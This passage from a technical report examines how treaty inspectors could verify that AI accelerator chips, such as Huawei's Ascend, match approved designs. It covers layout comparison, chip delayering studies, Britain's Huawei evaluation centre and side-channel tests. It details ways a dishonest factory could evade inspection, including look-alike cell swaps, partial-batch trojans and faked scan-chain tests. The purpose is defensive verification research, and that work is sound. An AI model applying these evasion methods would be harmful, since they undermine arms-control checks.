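Some routes will remain even in an honestly designed chip. Manufacturers link a chip's registers into long chains so that factory test machines can read and set them, and these chains run almost everywhere on the chip. Reviewers would have to confirm that the factory permanently disables the chains after testing. CCC and SRC recommend treating the other components on a chip as if they were deliberately malicious, and this approach suits the whole review.

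The decoy problem makes the review much larger, because every chip model and every revision of it would need its own search for bypasses.

### Tying the source design to the layout

Reviewers read the source design, but the factory receives the layout. A state could disclose one source design and send the factory a layout made from another, so reviewers have to show that the disclosed design and the layout describe the same circuit.

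The first stage is equivalence checking, a kind of formal verification that compares two versions of a design. Suppose the source design contains "A AND (B OR C)" and the netlist contains "(A AND B) OR (A AND C)". The checking tool connects both versions to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. It then searches for inputs that make this gate output 1. If it proves that none exist, the two versions are equivalent.

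The tool repeats this for the logic feeding each register. When both versions have matching registers, it can compare them within a single clock cycle, without following the circuit through time, so chip companies can use equivalence checking on designs too large for many other proofs. However, multipliers have long been difficult to check, and AI chips contain many of them.

The second stage compares the netlist with the layout. Software identifies the transistors from the shapes in the layout, follows the wires between them and checks that the resulting circuit matches the netlist. Chip companies run this check before sending any design to a factory. A treaty review would have to include the inside of every standard cell, because a comparison that only matches the names of cells would miss a trojan inside one. It would also have to account for parts with no logical function. Baker and colleagues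 specify that a layout should correspond to its netlist with no analogue additions, such as a small capacitor that slowly collects charge.

Factories adjust layouts so that they print reliably. CCC and SRC note that a factory usually consults the designers about these changes but may make some without their knowledge. Reviewers would also need the adjusted layout, since the masks reproduce that version.

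Baker and colleagues identify two problems with rerunning the design software on the reviewed source design to see whether it produces the same layout. The first is that this takes a lot of computing power. They cite a figure from Amazon Web Services of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design. The second is that the software may produce a different layout each time. It places millions of cells by searching for a good arrangement among an astronomical number of possible ones, and small differences in timing between parallel processors can change which arrangement it finds. An identical layout would be strong evidence that the original came from the reviewed source, but a different one would prove nothing, because both could have come from that source.

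Equivalence checking avoids that difficulty because it accepts any layout that implements the same circuit. The inspecting state can also run the comparison with its own tools, whereas rerunning the designer's software would reproduce any trojan that the software inserts.

All of this assumes that the inspected state supplies the netlist and layout as files. Recovering a circuit from images of a finished chip is harder, but inspectors must do it to confirm that the factory used the layout they approved.

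### Britain's review of Huawei's telecoms code

Britain has already tried to review the internal workings of Huawei's products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the equipment Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set HCSEC's priorities with the network operators. Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

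The staff had access to Huawei's source code and built copies of the operators' networks to test the equipment in realistic conditions. In 2018 a team of 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The board, which included officials, network operators and a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, adopted the report unanimously.

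Finding flaws was easier than showing that the reviewed code was the code in use. A program called a compiler turns the source code that engineers write into the binary file that runs on the equipment. HCSEC wanted to compile Huawei's source code itself and get a file equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. By early 2019 it had done this for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in their networks. Work on three more products was unfinished.

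The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's way of building software. Some compilers gave different results on different runs. The computers that assembled the products contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Components with the same version number differed significantly. British officials had first demanded better control of such things in 2010. HCSEC described many of the problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings.

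The board concluded that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It also reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects in Huawei's products resulted from Chinese state interference. Even accidental defects would be a problem for a treaty, because a deliberate flaw would be hard to distinguish from hundreds of accidental ones, and the designer could plausibly call it a mistake.

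By the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose source code HCSEC could link to the shipped software, and had promised the same for all new official releases sold to British carriers. But HCSEC saw no overall improvement in product quality. American sanctions had also changed Huawei's supply chain, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about them.

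It therefore took ten years from the centre's opening to achieve a modest number of successful matches, even though Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate. Chip reviewers would have the advantage that a layout stays fixed for a whole production run, whereas HCSEC faced a stream of software versions that differed between operators. The reviewers' final step would be harder, though, because checking what a chip contains means imaging silicon, while HCSEC could read a file. The most useful precaution would be to demand an orderly and repeatable design process before the first chip goes into production.

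An inspected state could also hold up a review for months by delivering hardware late. In 2020 Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that HCSEC had requested, though the HCSEC Oversight Board found that this had done no harm.

### Choices that nobody explains

Some parts of a design pass every test and still arouse suspicion because reviewers don't know why the designer chose them. A well-known example is a set of numbers from the US National Security Agency.

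In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used to sign and protect data. The designers had produced each curve by passing a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. This was meant to show that nobody had designed the curve to be weak. But the NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). An agency that secretly knew of a rare kind of weak curve could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

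The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into another published standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but this did not settle the matter because nobody could find a phrase that produced them.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA had started in 1997 and 1998 with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he wrote his own version of the procedure and obtained the published seeds.

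The discovery limits how much choice the NSA had. Valsorda generously allows the agency any second in two years as a starting time, which is about 2²⁶ options, and any of the first 16 acceptable curves from each. That makes about 2³⁰ possibilities, or roughly a billion. Earlier critics had described an attack that needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have used its remaining choice to plant a backdoor. One small puzzle is that the published list omits about half of the seeds that seem to qualify, and nobody has found the reason.

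Most specialists had trusted the curves, but doubts lasted for more than a quarter of a century, and Valsorda thinks they damaged confidence in sound encryption. A sentence of explanation in the original standard could have prevented this. A chip design contains thousands of comparable choices, including fixed numbers in encryption circuits, spare registers and undocumented commands. If the designer can't say where they came from, reviewers may be unable to show that they are harmless or that they are malicious.

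Reviewers can also apply the method of counting possibilities by asking how many alternatives the designer could have chosen while still satisfying the stated reason. The rule "use the first 256 binary digits of pi" leaves hardly any room for manipulation, but under the rule "use a random number" the designer could have picked any value. In that case, the parties would do better to generate the number together.

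### Reviewing an existing design or making a new one together

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to obtain a security block that rival states could accept. The parties could review an existing design or design a new one jointly.

Using an existing design is quicker and cheaper than developing a new one, and it could serve as an interim standard. But commercial designs have weaknesses because their makers prepared for attackers less determined than a state and hurried to release products before their competitors. The security functions are also often so entangled with the rest of a company's chip that other manufacturers couldn't easily copy them. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid many of these problems, although Aarne and Petrie note that these projects usually have limited resources, which governments could easily increase.

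Even a published design can contain a subtle planted flaw, so Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review in which the designers justify every choice. They expect that some states would remain unconvinced and insist on a new design. In a joint project, each side would have to defend its proposals against the alternatives before the other side accepted them, so it would be harder to include a choice made for a hidden purpose. The engineers would also record their reasons as they worked, instead of trying to remember them decades later as the NSA's employees did.

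Joint design would take longer and require engineers from rival states to work closely on security technology. But it would protect the inspected state too, which has its own reasons to fear a block designed by a foreign government. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches. Reviewers can check finished software, firmware and chip logic, partly by formal verification, so the parties could adapt existing designs for these. Tamper-resistant enclosures are much harder to verify, so the case for a new joint design is stronger there.

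A jointly designed block for China's chips would still need review. The parties could agree on the source design, but someone would have to turn it into a layout using SMIC's standard cells and design rules. Reviewers would then have to check that layout against the source design and search each chip for bypasses.

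## Taking chips apart and comparing them with the design

After reviewers approve a layout, inspectors still have to find out whether the factory used it. The most direct method is to strip finished chips one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys every chip examined. Chip companies already take products apart this way to trace manufacturing faults and gather evidence for patent disputes.

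### Removing the layers and taking the pictures

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware. It divides the work into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, stitching the images together, recognising the parts and extracting the netlist.

To prepare a chip, technicians first dissolve a plastic package in acid or mill off a metal lid, which in an advanced package may cover several dies. In an Ascend 950, inspectors would have to free both compute dies. Technicians also often sacrifice one sample, cutting straight through it to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is.

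They can then start delayering the other samples. Depending on the material, they use liquid chemicals, polishing, reactive gases or a beam of ions that knocks atoms off the surface. The surface has to stay flat. If one corner wears away faster than the rest, the microscope will show parts of two layers in one picture. They also have to stop at the right depth, since going slightly too far destroys the layer they want to photograph next.

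Inspectors can take a chip apart from either side of the die. Starting from the top, they reach the wiring first and the transistors last, while from the back they reach the transistors soon after removing the bare silicon underneath. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, recommend starting from the back for 10 nm chips. They grind the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres, remove the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors, and then use an ion beam to expose the wiring one layer at a time.

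A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the exposed surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. Each picture covers only a tiny part of the die, so neighbouring pictures have to overlap for software to join them. Small errors in joining can add up across thousands of pictures, so better programs adjust many pictures together.

The software must also line up each finished layer with the ones above and below. The smallest wire pitch on SMIC's N+3 process is 32.5 nanometres, so a misalignment of that size could make a connection appear to land on the neighbouring wire.

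### Recognising cells and recovering the circuit

Software next has to label the wires, transistor gates and vias (small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next) in the pictures. Researchers once did this by hand on printed photographs. Neural networks now do it best, but they need many labelled examples, and a network trained on one chip often performs poorly on another because materials, shapes and microscope settings differ. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still describes accurate labelling as a challenge. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will always have to correct some results.

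If inspectors have a layout, they know which standard cell belongs at each position, and software only has to check whether the cell in the labelled picture matches. Without a layout, they have to recover the circuit from the labelled pictures alone. The software identifies the transistors in each cell, works out which logic function they perform, and follows the wires and vias from cell to cell until it has a complete netlist.

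Labelling errors matter much more when recovering the circuit than when comparing it with a layout. A few wrongly labelled pixels can make two separate wires appear to touch. If a chip had a billion connections and the software got one in a million wrong, the recovered netlist would contain about 1,000 errors. An equivalence checker would report many of them as differences from the approved design, and analysts would have to check the pictures to see whether any were real. Automatic checks can catch some errors by looking for features that no factory would print, such as a wire that is too thin. Karadağ and colleagues also criticise researchers for measuring success in correctly labelled pixels, since thousands of wrong pixels along the edge of a wire may be harmless, while a handful between two wires changes the recovered circuit.

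Inspectors who trust the layout could skip most of this work, but they would still want to recover parts of the circuit as an independent check, especially around the security block.

### The 2023 test on four chips

The most informative public test of layout comparison comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues studied how well inspectors could find small changes that a dishonest factory had made. They used four real chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, which together contained 3,410,580 standard cells.

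Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that he altered the layout files instead of the chips, because nobody could add trojans to the chips after manufacture. The searchers still had to find a few differences between the chip and the layout without being told where they were.

Each altered file contained ten discrepancies at random positions. Designers fill the gaps between a chip's working cells with filler cells that do nothing. Four of the discrepancies simulated cells added in these gaps, where the chip had a working cell but the file showed filler. The other six simulated replaced cells, where the chip had one kind of working cell and the file showed another.

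The searchers opened each package with a milling machine, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed only the bottom layer, which contains the cells. They then matched the pictures to the layout. Shifting and scaling weren't enough for this because the stitched pictures were slightly distorted. To find added cells, their software checked for vias where there should have been filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout and flagged any that differed too much.

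| Chip | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

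The software found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nanometre chip, which had the smallest features, and they made up half of the replacements on that chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and analysts could check these by eye.

The number of false alarms did not rise steadily as the features shrank, partly because of dirt. Debris or dust affected 161 cells across the four chips, and on the 28 nanometre chip a single speck or hair can hide a whole row. The team worked without a clean room or a microscope designed for photographing chips, and Ruhr University Bochum expects that both would improve the results. An official inspection laboratory would presumably have them.

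### A better comparison method

The team published its pictures, layouts and software, which is unusual in this field. Karadağ and colleagues found only 30 published sets of tools or data among the 187 papers, and could reproduce the main results with seven of them. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the published pictures to ask whether the misses on the smallest chip resulted from poor pictures or from the cells themselves.

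The method records only the positions of the vias, which show up as bright spots in each picture. To build a reference for one type of cell, the software lines up 50 examples from the chip and keeps only the spots that appear in most of them, so a speck of dust on one example is left out. People checked the references by hand, and fewer than a tenth needed correction.

The software compares two cells by sliding one pattern over the other until as many vias as possible coincide. The similarity score is the number of matching vias divided by the total number, so identical patterns score 1. In an example from Dorschel and colleagues, two cells have 16 vias in total, of which 12 match, for a score of 0.75.

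Dorschel and colleagues also changed the rule for raising an alarm. Puschner and colleagues flagged a cell if it looked too different from its stated type, so damage to the picture could set off an alarm. The new rule flags a cell only if it fits another type clearly better than its stated one. A false spot usually makes the cell fit every type less well, so it rarely makes a wrong type look like the best match.

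The new method found all 24 replaced cells on the four chips. The table compares the new method's false alarms with those of the earlier method. It covers only the search for replaced cells, so two of the 2023 figures are lower than in the previous table.

| Chip | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, 2026 method | Pairs with identical via patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 | 1 |
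| 65 nm | 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 | 5 |

Dorschel and colleagues write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their detailed results show a fall on only two. False alarms rose slightly on the 40-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip, they rose so much that the method was almost unusable on its own, because the software misidentified bright blemishes in the pictures as vias. The older method worked better on those pictures, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

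Zero misses in 24 attempts is encouraging, but the true miss rate could be substantial. If it were 12 per cent, a run of 24 successes would still happen about one time in twenty. The planted changes were also random, whereas a cheater would choose the ones hardest to see.

### Cells that look alike

To find out what a careful cheater could do, Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Width matters because a factory can swap two cells neatly only if they occupy the same space. Most pairs looked clearly different, but all four cell libraries contained pairs that were nearly indistinguishable, and three contained pairs with identical via patterns.

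The cells in these pairs usually do opposite things. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter swaps 1s and 0s. On the 28 nanometre chip, some buffers and inverters had identical via patterns. When Dorschel and colleagues tested their software on individual cells from the identical pairs, it failed to tell them apart most of the time.

One reversed signal can matter a great deal in a security block if it means "allow" or "refuse". To show this, Dorschel and colleagues prepared layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and swapped two cells in a 28 nanometre version and three in a 65 nanometre version. The altered processor gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture it, but the published pictures showed most of the cells involved, so they could tell that this kind of inspection would miss the swap.

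Sharper pictures would not solve this problem, because two cells with the same via pattern look identical even in a perfect picture of the vias. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring as well would distinguish some pairs, but not the most similar ones, and it requires more preparation. Microscopy that is sensitive to the chemical make-up of the silicon might distinguish more, though Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole die.

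The look-alike problem also seems to get worse as features shrink. The average similarity between cells was 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.50 on the 28 nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues think this is because cells become more regular as factories pack them more tightly, and they predict that the trend will continue. They studied only one library of each size, so they could not rule out that the cells in this 28 nanometre library were unusually similar.

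### Barring look-alike cells

The remedy is to leave look-alike cells out of the design. Chip design software lets engineers forbid certain cells and builds the same functions from others. Dorschel and colleagues forbade the nine cell types that made up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. Their processor grew by 0.013 per cent, its timing changed by 0.047 per cent and its power use changed by 0.022 per cent. Changes of this size are negligible for a security block.

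A dishonest factory could still swap a forbidden cell into the chip, but the swap would show up in the pictures because every cell in the approved layout would look different from the forbidden ones. Dorschel and colleagues would also like factories to design libraries in which no two types of cell share a via pattern.

An agreement could apply the rule to the security block and to every circuit that carries commands past it. The inspected state would disclose its cell library, and inspectors would use software to compare all the via patterns and list the pairs to avoid. They would need to do this only once for each library, and could then check automatically that a proposed layout contained none of the barred cells. The rule wouldn't help with existing Ascend chips, because it has to apply before production.

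### When the designer and the factory both cheat

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of trojans. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption, and also exclude dishonest employees at the design company, compromised design software and trojans in circuit blocks bought from other companies. In a treaty inspection, the state under suspicion supplies the layout, and comparing the chip with it cannot expose a trojan that is in both. A perfect match is therefore useful only if reviewers have already searched that exact layout file for trojans. Inspectors can use the file's hash to confirm that it is the one the reviewers searched.

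Dorschel and colleagues build the reference for each cell type from 50 examples on the chip under inspection, which works well when only a few cells are false. If a factory made the same change to every cell of one type, the reference would contain that change too, and the comparison would show no difference. Inspectors can avoid this by building the references from the approved cell library instead. Dorschel and colleagues consider this possible and probably cheaper.

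The attacker in the 2026 study is also limited to replacing one cell with another from the same library. This is a reasonable model of a single dishonest employee or a hacker who gets hold of the files, but a government that controls the factory could do far more. For example, it could rearrange the wires without changing the cells, and pictures of the bottom layer would show nothing unusual. Inspectors would have to photograph the wiring layers too, which takes much longer than either study's procedure. Some changes leave no geometric trace, so comparing shapes cannot reveal them.

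Dorschel and colleagues say that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an essentially unrestricted attacker. They are writing about a commercial customer, but treaty inspectors who can enter the factory and insist on a design that is easy to inspect could be in a better position. Even so, inspectors should not apply the detection rates from either study to a state that has read both papers and chosen its changes accordingly.

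A dishonest factory could also alter only some of its chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the factory could make a small part of a batch with a separate mask, so taking apart a few chips and finding them unaltered would not show that the rest are too.

### Evidence at 7 nanometres and below

Huawei's current chips have much smaller features than any of the four in the 2023 test. Nobody appears to have published a similar test, with planted changes and a count of those missed, on a finished chip of the 7 nanometre class or smaller.

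Karadağ and colleagues found that public research had fallen well behind the industry. Forty of the papers on taking chips apart state the process size, and most of these cover processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which factories introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, transistors with an upright fin that factories adopted around 2012 and that SMIC uses in its 7 nanometre-class chips. None covers the newer transistors whose gate completely surrounds the channel.

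The main obstacle is getting clean images of enough of the chip, since microscopes can already see small enough features. ZEISS's *Logic and Memory*, a page from a German microscope maker, shows electron microscope images of a 7 nanometre memory circuit. PARADIM (2026), a US research facility, has imaged the inside of a modern transistor in three dimensions, with atomic-scale detail. Commercial laboratories have also measured the wires in chips made with SMIC's N+3 process. But these images cover very small areas, and inspectors would need good pictures of billions of transistors, with almost no dirt or damage anywhere.

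The work by DiBattista and colleagues on delayering 10-nanometre chips comes closest to that. It grew out of a research programme funded by the US intelligence agencies, and it shows that technicians can strip a whole chip evenly enough to photograph its layers. The researchers did not test whether analysts could then find hidden changes.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres that used chip layouts rather than finished chips. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to make layouts that left an attacker no room to add a trojan. Three attackers found weaknesses in even the best layouts. Inspectors therefore can't rely on a tightly packed layout to keep trojans out, and still need to examine the silicon.

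Public research may understate what governments can do. Karadağ and colleagues write that the cost of the equipment limits practical use mainly to national security and supply-chain protection, and agencies have little reason to publish their results. But negotiators should not assume that governments have a secret capability. A trial with planted changes on an N+3 chip, or on another chip with similar features, would be much better evidence than extrapolating from 28 nanometres.

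### Time and cost

Karadağ and colleagues say that the equipment for preparing and photographing samples costs millions of dollars. There seems to be no published price for fully examining one AI chip, but the 2023 test allows a rough estimate of how long it would take.

Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. The two compute dies of an Ascend 950 cover about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to photograph a single layer. The Ascend's smaller features would also require finer pictures. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels and increase the time to almost 14 years.

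*Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) proposed imaging chip layers faster by using many electron beams at once, and ZEISS's *Speed revolution* describes a commercial microscope with 91 beams. If 91 beams worked 91 times as fast as one, the same layer would take about eight weeks. A full examination would also cover the wiring layers, although the upper ones have thicker wires and need less detail.

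Computing time is a smaller problem. For the 28 nanometre chip, Dorschel and colleagues needed about a day on an ordinary laptop, most of it spent finding the vias, and two to four hours of manual review. But the number of false alarms grows with the size of the chip. They had 91 at 28 nanometres, or one for every 16,000 cells. If an Ascend 950 has 90 billion transistors and its cells average ten transistors each, the same rate would produce about 560,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than four working years. The true figure could be much lower, because much of a real chip is memory, which inspectors would check in other ways. Better pictures would reduce it further.

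Inspectors would also have to destroy more than one chip to get one complete set of pictures. Besides the sample they cut open at the start, they need spares, because a mistake in delayering cannot be undone and dirt may hide different places on different samples. Losing a few dozen chips would be trivial compared with the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei expects to make in 2026. The main expense would be the laboratory and its staff.

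### Photographing many copies at once

Baker and colleagues propose shortening the wait by doing parts of the work in parallel. Normally a laboratory photographs one layer, removes it and moves on to the next. If it has one copy of the chip for each layer, it can strip each copy to a different depth and photograph them all at the same time. It can also photograph the same layer on several copies to remove random noise, and use many electron beams on each copy. They note that mask-making machines already use up to 260,000 beams.

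If inspectors wanted to check 16 layers of a chip, a laboratory with 16 microscopes could image each layer on a separate copy and finish in roughly the time that one layer takes. It would still have to delayer each copy down to its target layer. If each microscope and its preparation equipment cost a few million dollars, the set would cost tens of millions. This seems affordable for a treaty between major powers, and the laboratory could use the equipment for years.

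Parallel imaging is weaker if the factory alters only some chips, because inspectors photograph a different layer of each copy and never see all the layers of any one copy. Suppose an alteration changes two of the 16 layers. With 16 copies, inspectors have only two chances to catch it, since the other 14 pictures would look normal even if those copies were altered. Examining every layer of all 16 copies would give 16 chances. Parallel imaging is therefore best for checking quickly that a production run follows the approved layout, and a few chips should still go through the full sequence.

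### Photographing only the security block

Baker and colleagues also suggest photographing only certain parts of the chip, such as the security block. This would save far more time than adding microscopes. Petrie (2025) estimates that a security block could need fewer than 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, it would fit into a square less than 20 micrometres wide. A single-beam microscope with the speed of the 2023 test, but pixels half as wide, could photograph one layer of the block in a few minutes. A block of ten million transistors, large enough for a processor and several encryption circuits, would take about half a day per layer.

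False alarms would also be rare. With ten transistors per cell, Petrie's block would have about 4,000 cells, and at one false alarm per 16,000 cells, most inspections would produce none. Analysts could check every cell by eye, recover the block's complete netlist and compare it with the source design.

The same approach would work for the permanent start-up code. Baker and colleagues suggest reading the code from pictures of the memory that holds it, instead of relying on the firmware's measurement of itself. They would limit this to the first program the chip runs, which can then check the others.

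But pictures of the block alone cannot rule out that it is a decoy. Petrie's design reduces this risk by allowing for up to 10,000 blocks spread across a chip, which together would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Routing work around thousands of blocks would be harder than routing it around one, though inspectors would have to confirm that each block controlled the circuits next to it. With a single block, they would need to photograph the block, the path that commands take from it to the arithmetic units, and any place where another circuit could join that path. The approved layout shows where those places should be, but a dishonest factory could add a bypass elsewhere, so inspectors would need to examine at least some samples completely.

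Inspectors can measure each chip's electrical behaviour before they destroy it by opening it. If the chip turns out to match the approved layout, its measurements can serve as a golden reference for checking chips that inspectors want to keep intact.

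## Testing wafers and working chips without destroying them

Taking chips apart gives detailed evidence about a few dozen of them. For the million or more that stay in use, inspectors need methods that leave a chip working. Factories already measure every wafer they make, and researchers have examined finished chips with infrared light, lasers and X-rays. The quick methods miss small changes, and those that detect them cover only tiny areas.

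### What the factory already measures

Factories inspect wafers repeatedly while building up the layers. Optical inspection tools photograph each die and compare it with its neighbours. The dies should be identical, so a difference in brightness usually marks a particle, a scratch or a broken wire. These tools can cover a wafer in roughly an hour or less and detect faults a few tens of nanometres across, though they cannot show a fault's exact shape. Electron-beam tools resolve finer detail and can also reveal wires that have lost their connection to the silicon, because those wires charge up under the beam. They are much slower, so factories use them on small areas of selected wafers. Both kinds of tool record the coordinates of the defects they find and pictures of some of them.

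Comparing neighbouring dies reveals only the differences between them, so it misses a trojan drawn into the mask for every die. Inspectors could instead ask for a comparison with the approved layout. Jacob and colleagues patented a method that does this with three-dimensional images, but the inspected state would operate the machines that take the underlying measurements.

After adding the last layer, the factory tests each die electrically. A card of fine needles touches the die's contacts, and a test machine measures the idle current, checks the memory and runs logic tests. This takes seconds to minutes per die and produces a wafer map, which records the results for each position on the wafer.

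The logic tests use the long chains of registers that run through the chip. The machine loads a pattern of 1s and 0s into a chain, lets the circuits run briefly, and compares the output with the expected result. Software uses the netlist to choose patterns so that a wire stuck at 0 or 1 would change at least one result. A trojan added by the factory isn't in the netlist, so the software doesn't choose any patterns to detect it. If the trojan's trigger needs 32 signals to equal 1 at the same moment, and each signal is 1 half the time, the chance that 10,000 patterns would set it off is about 10,000/2³², or 1 in 430,000.

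A trojan can also fake the results. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang points out that a chip can detect when a chain test is running. Extra circuits could then return the correct answers during the test and behave differently afterwards.

Factory tests also miss many accidental faults. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation (2026)* puts the number of defective data-centre processors that pass these tests at ten or more times the industry's targets. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a chip has not been sabotaged.

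### Comparing power use and emissions

Every gate leaks a little current when idle and draws more when it switches. Switching also produces a weak electromagnetic field. Extra gates should therefore change a chip's power use and emissions. Inspectors can run the same program on many chips, measure each one's supply current or hold a small antenna over it, and look for chips whose readings differ from the rest. Each measurement might take a few minutes.

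Chips without trojans also differ from each other, because no factory makes every transistor exactly alike, and these differences can hide a trojan. Suppose an accelerator has nine billion gates and draws 500 watts, and chips without trojans typically differ from the average by 3 per cent, or 15 watts. If a trojan adds 1,000 gates that are as active as the others, they draw about 56 millionths of a watt. The normal variation is about 270,000 times larger. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because it averages out the instrument's noise but not the differences between chips.

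The comparison becomes much more sensitive if inspectors can measure the security block alone, for example through its own power contact. Petrie's small block would have about 4,000 gates, so a trojan of 100 gates would raise its power use by 2.5 per cent. With the same 3 per cent variation, a single altered chip still wouldn't stand out. But if inspectors compared the average of 50 altered chips with the average of 50 clean ones, the two would typically differ by only 0.6 per cent by chance, so the trojan's 2.5 per cent would be clear. A dormant trojan would be harder to find because its gates would rarely switch.

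Measurements of a whole chip can miss even a fairly large addition. bunnie (2026), in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, considers a few kilobytes of memory hidden in the Baochip-1x, a small security-oriented chip made on a 22 nanometre process. Four kilobytes would need almost 200,000 transistors at the usual six per bit, but the extra power they used would be indistinguishable from normal differences between chips. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, note a similar limit in earlier research, where power and emission methods find a trojan only if its trigger has enough gates or lies far enough from the signals it monitors.

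### When the inspected state supplies every chip

The example with 50 altered chips works only if inspectors also have 50 clean ones, but here every chip comes from the inspected state. Software can sort chips into groups with similar emissions even when inspectors don't know which group is clean, but Krachenfels and colleagues point out that this requires at least one clean chip in the sample. If the state puts the same trojan in every chip, the software finds only one group and does not detect the trojan.

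Inspectors can build a reference by measuring chips before taking them apart, but they should choose those chips at random. Otherwise the state could offer unaltered chips that draw unusually high power, making altered chips look normal by comparison. Any alteration that the microscope misses, which could include a change in doping, would also become part of the reference.

Inspectors could also compare parts of the same chip. An AI chip contains many identical arithmetic cores, and manufacturing variation affects neighbouring ones in similar ways. A trojan in a single core might therefore stand out, but one that is in every core would not.

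Inspectors can also look for changes in one chip's behaviour over time. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, check whether a chip's electromagnetic emissions fall into clearly separate groups. In tests on encryption circuits with four different trojans, the method distinguished normal operation from operation with an active trojan without a clean chip for comparison. In a treaty inspection, however, the operator may know the secret trigger and would avoid using it while inspectors were measuring.

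Inspectors could instead calculate the expected power use from the approved layout. That removes the need for a clean chip, but the calculation depends on a model of the factory's transistors, and the inspected state would also supply that model. Small errors in the model could hide a small trojan.

### Infrared imaging through the back of the chip

Images avoid part of the reference problem because inspectors can compare them directly with the approved layout. Silicon blocks visible light but transmits infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and above. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses infrared light to photograph a chip through its back while it is still attached to a circuit board. The light reflects off the metal layers nearest the transistors, and a digital camera without its infrared filter records the image.

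The equipment is cheap. In *IRIS*, the slides for a later talk, bunnie puts the cost of a manual set-up at less than €300 and an automatic one at about €5,000. The automatic machine takes seconds per square millimetre. At five seconds per square millimetre, it would photograph both compute dies of an Ascend 950 in a little over an hour.

The images show details down to about one micrometre, which is enough to count large features, such as memory blocks and the circuits that connect to the outside. Medium-sized features can be measured approximately, and Huang expects to estimate the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns even on processes below 10 nanometres. Individual gates are usually too small to see, although Huang's images of a 130 nanometre chip are sharp enough for a reasonable count of them. At 22 nanometres, hidden circuitry could amount to at most a couple of dozen extra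 flip-flops, which are one-bit registers. On the most advanced processes, the limit would probably be hundreds of gates.

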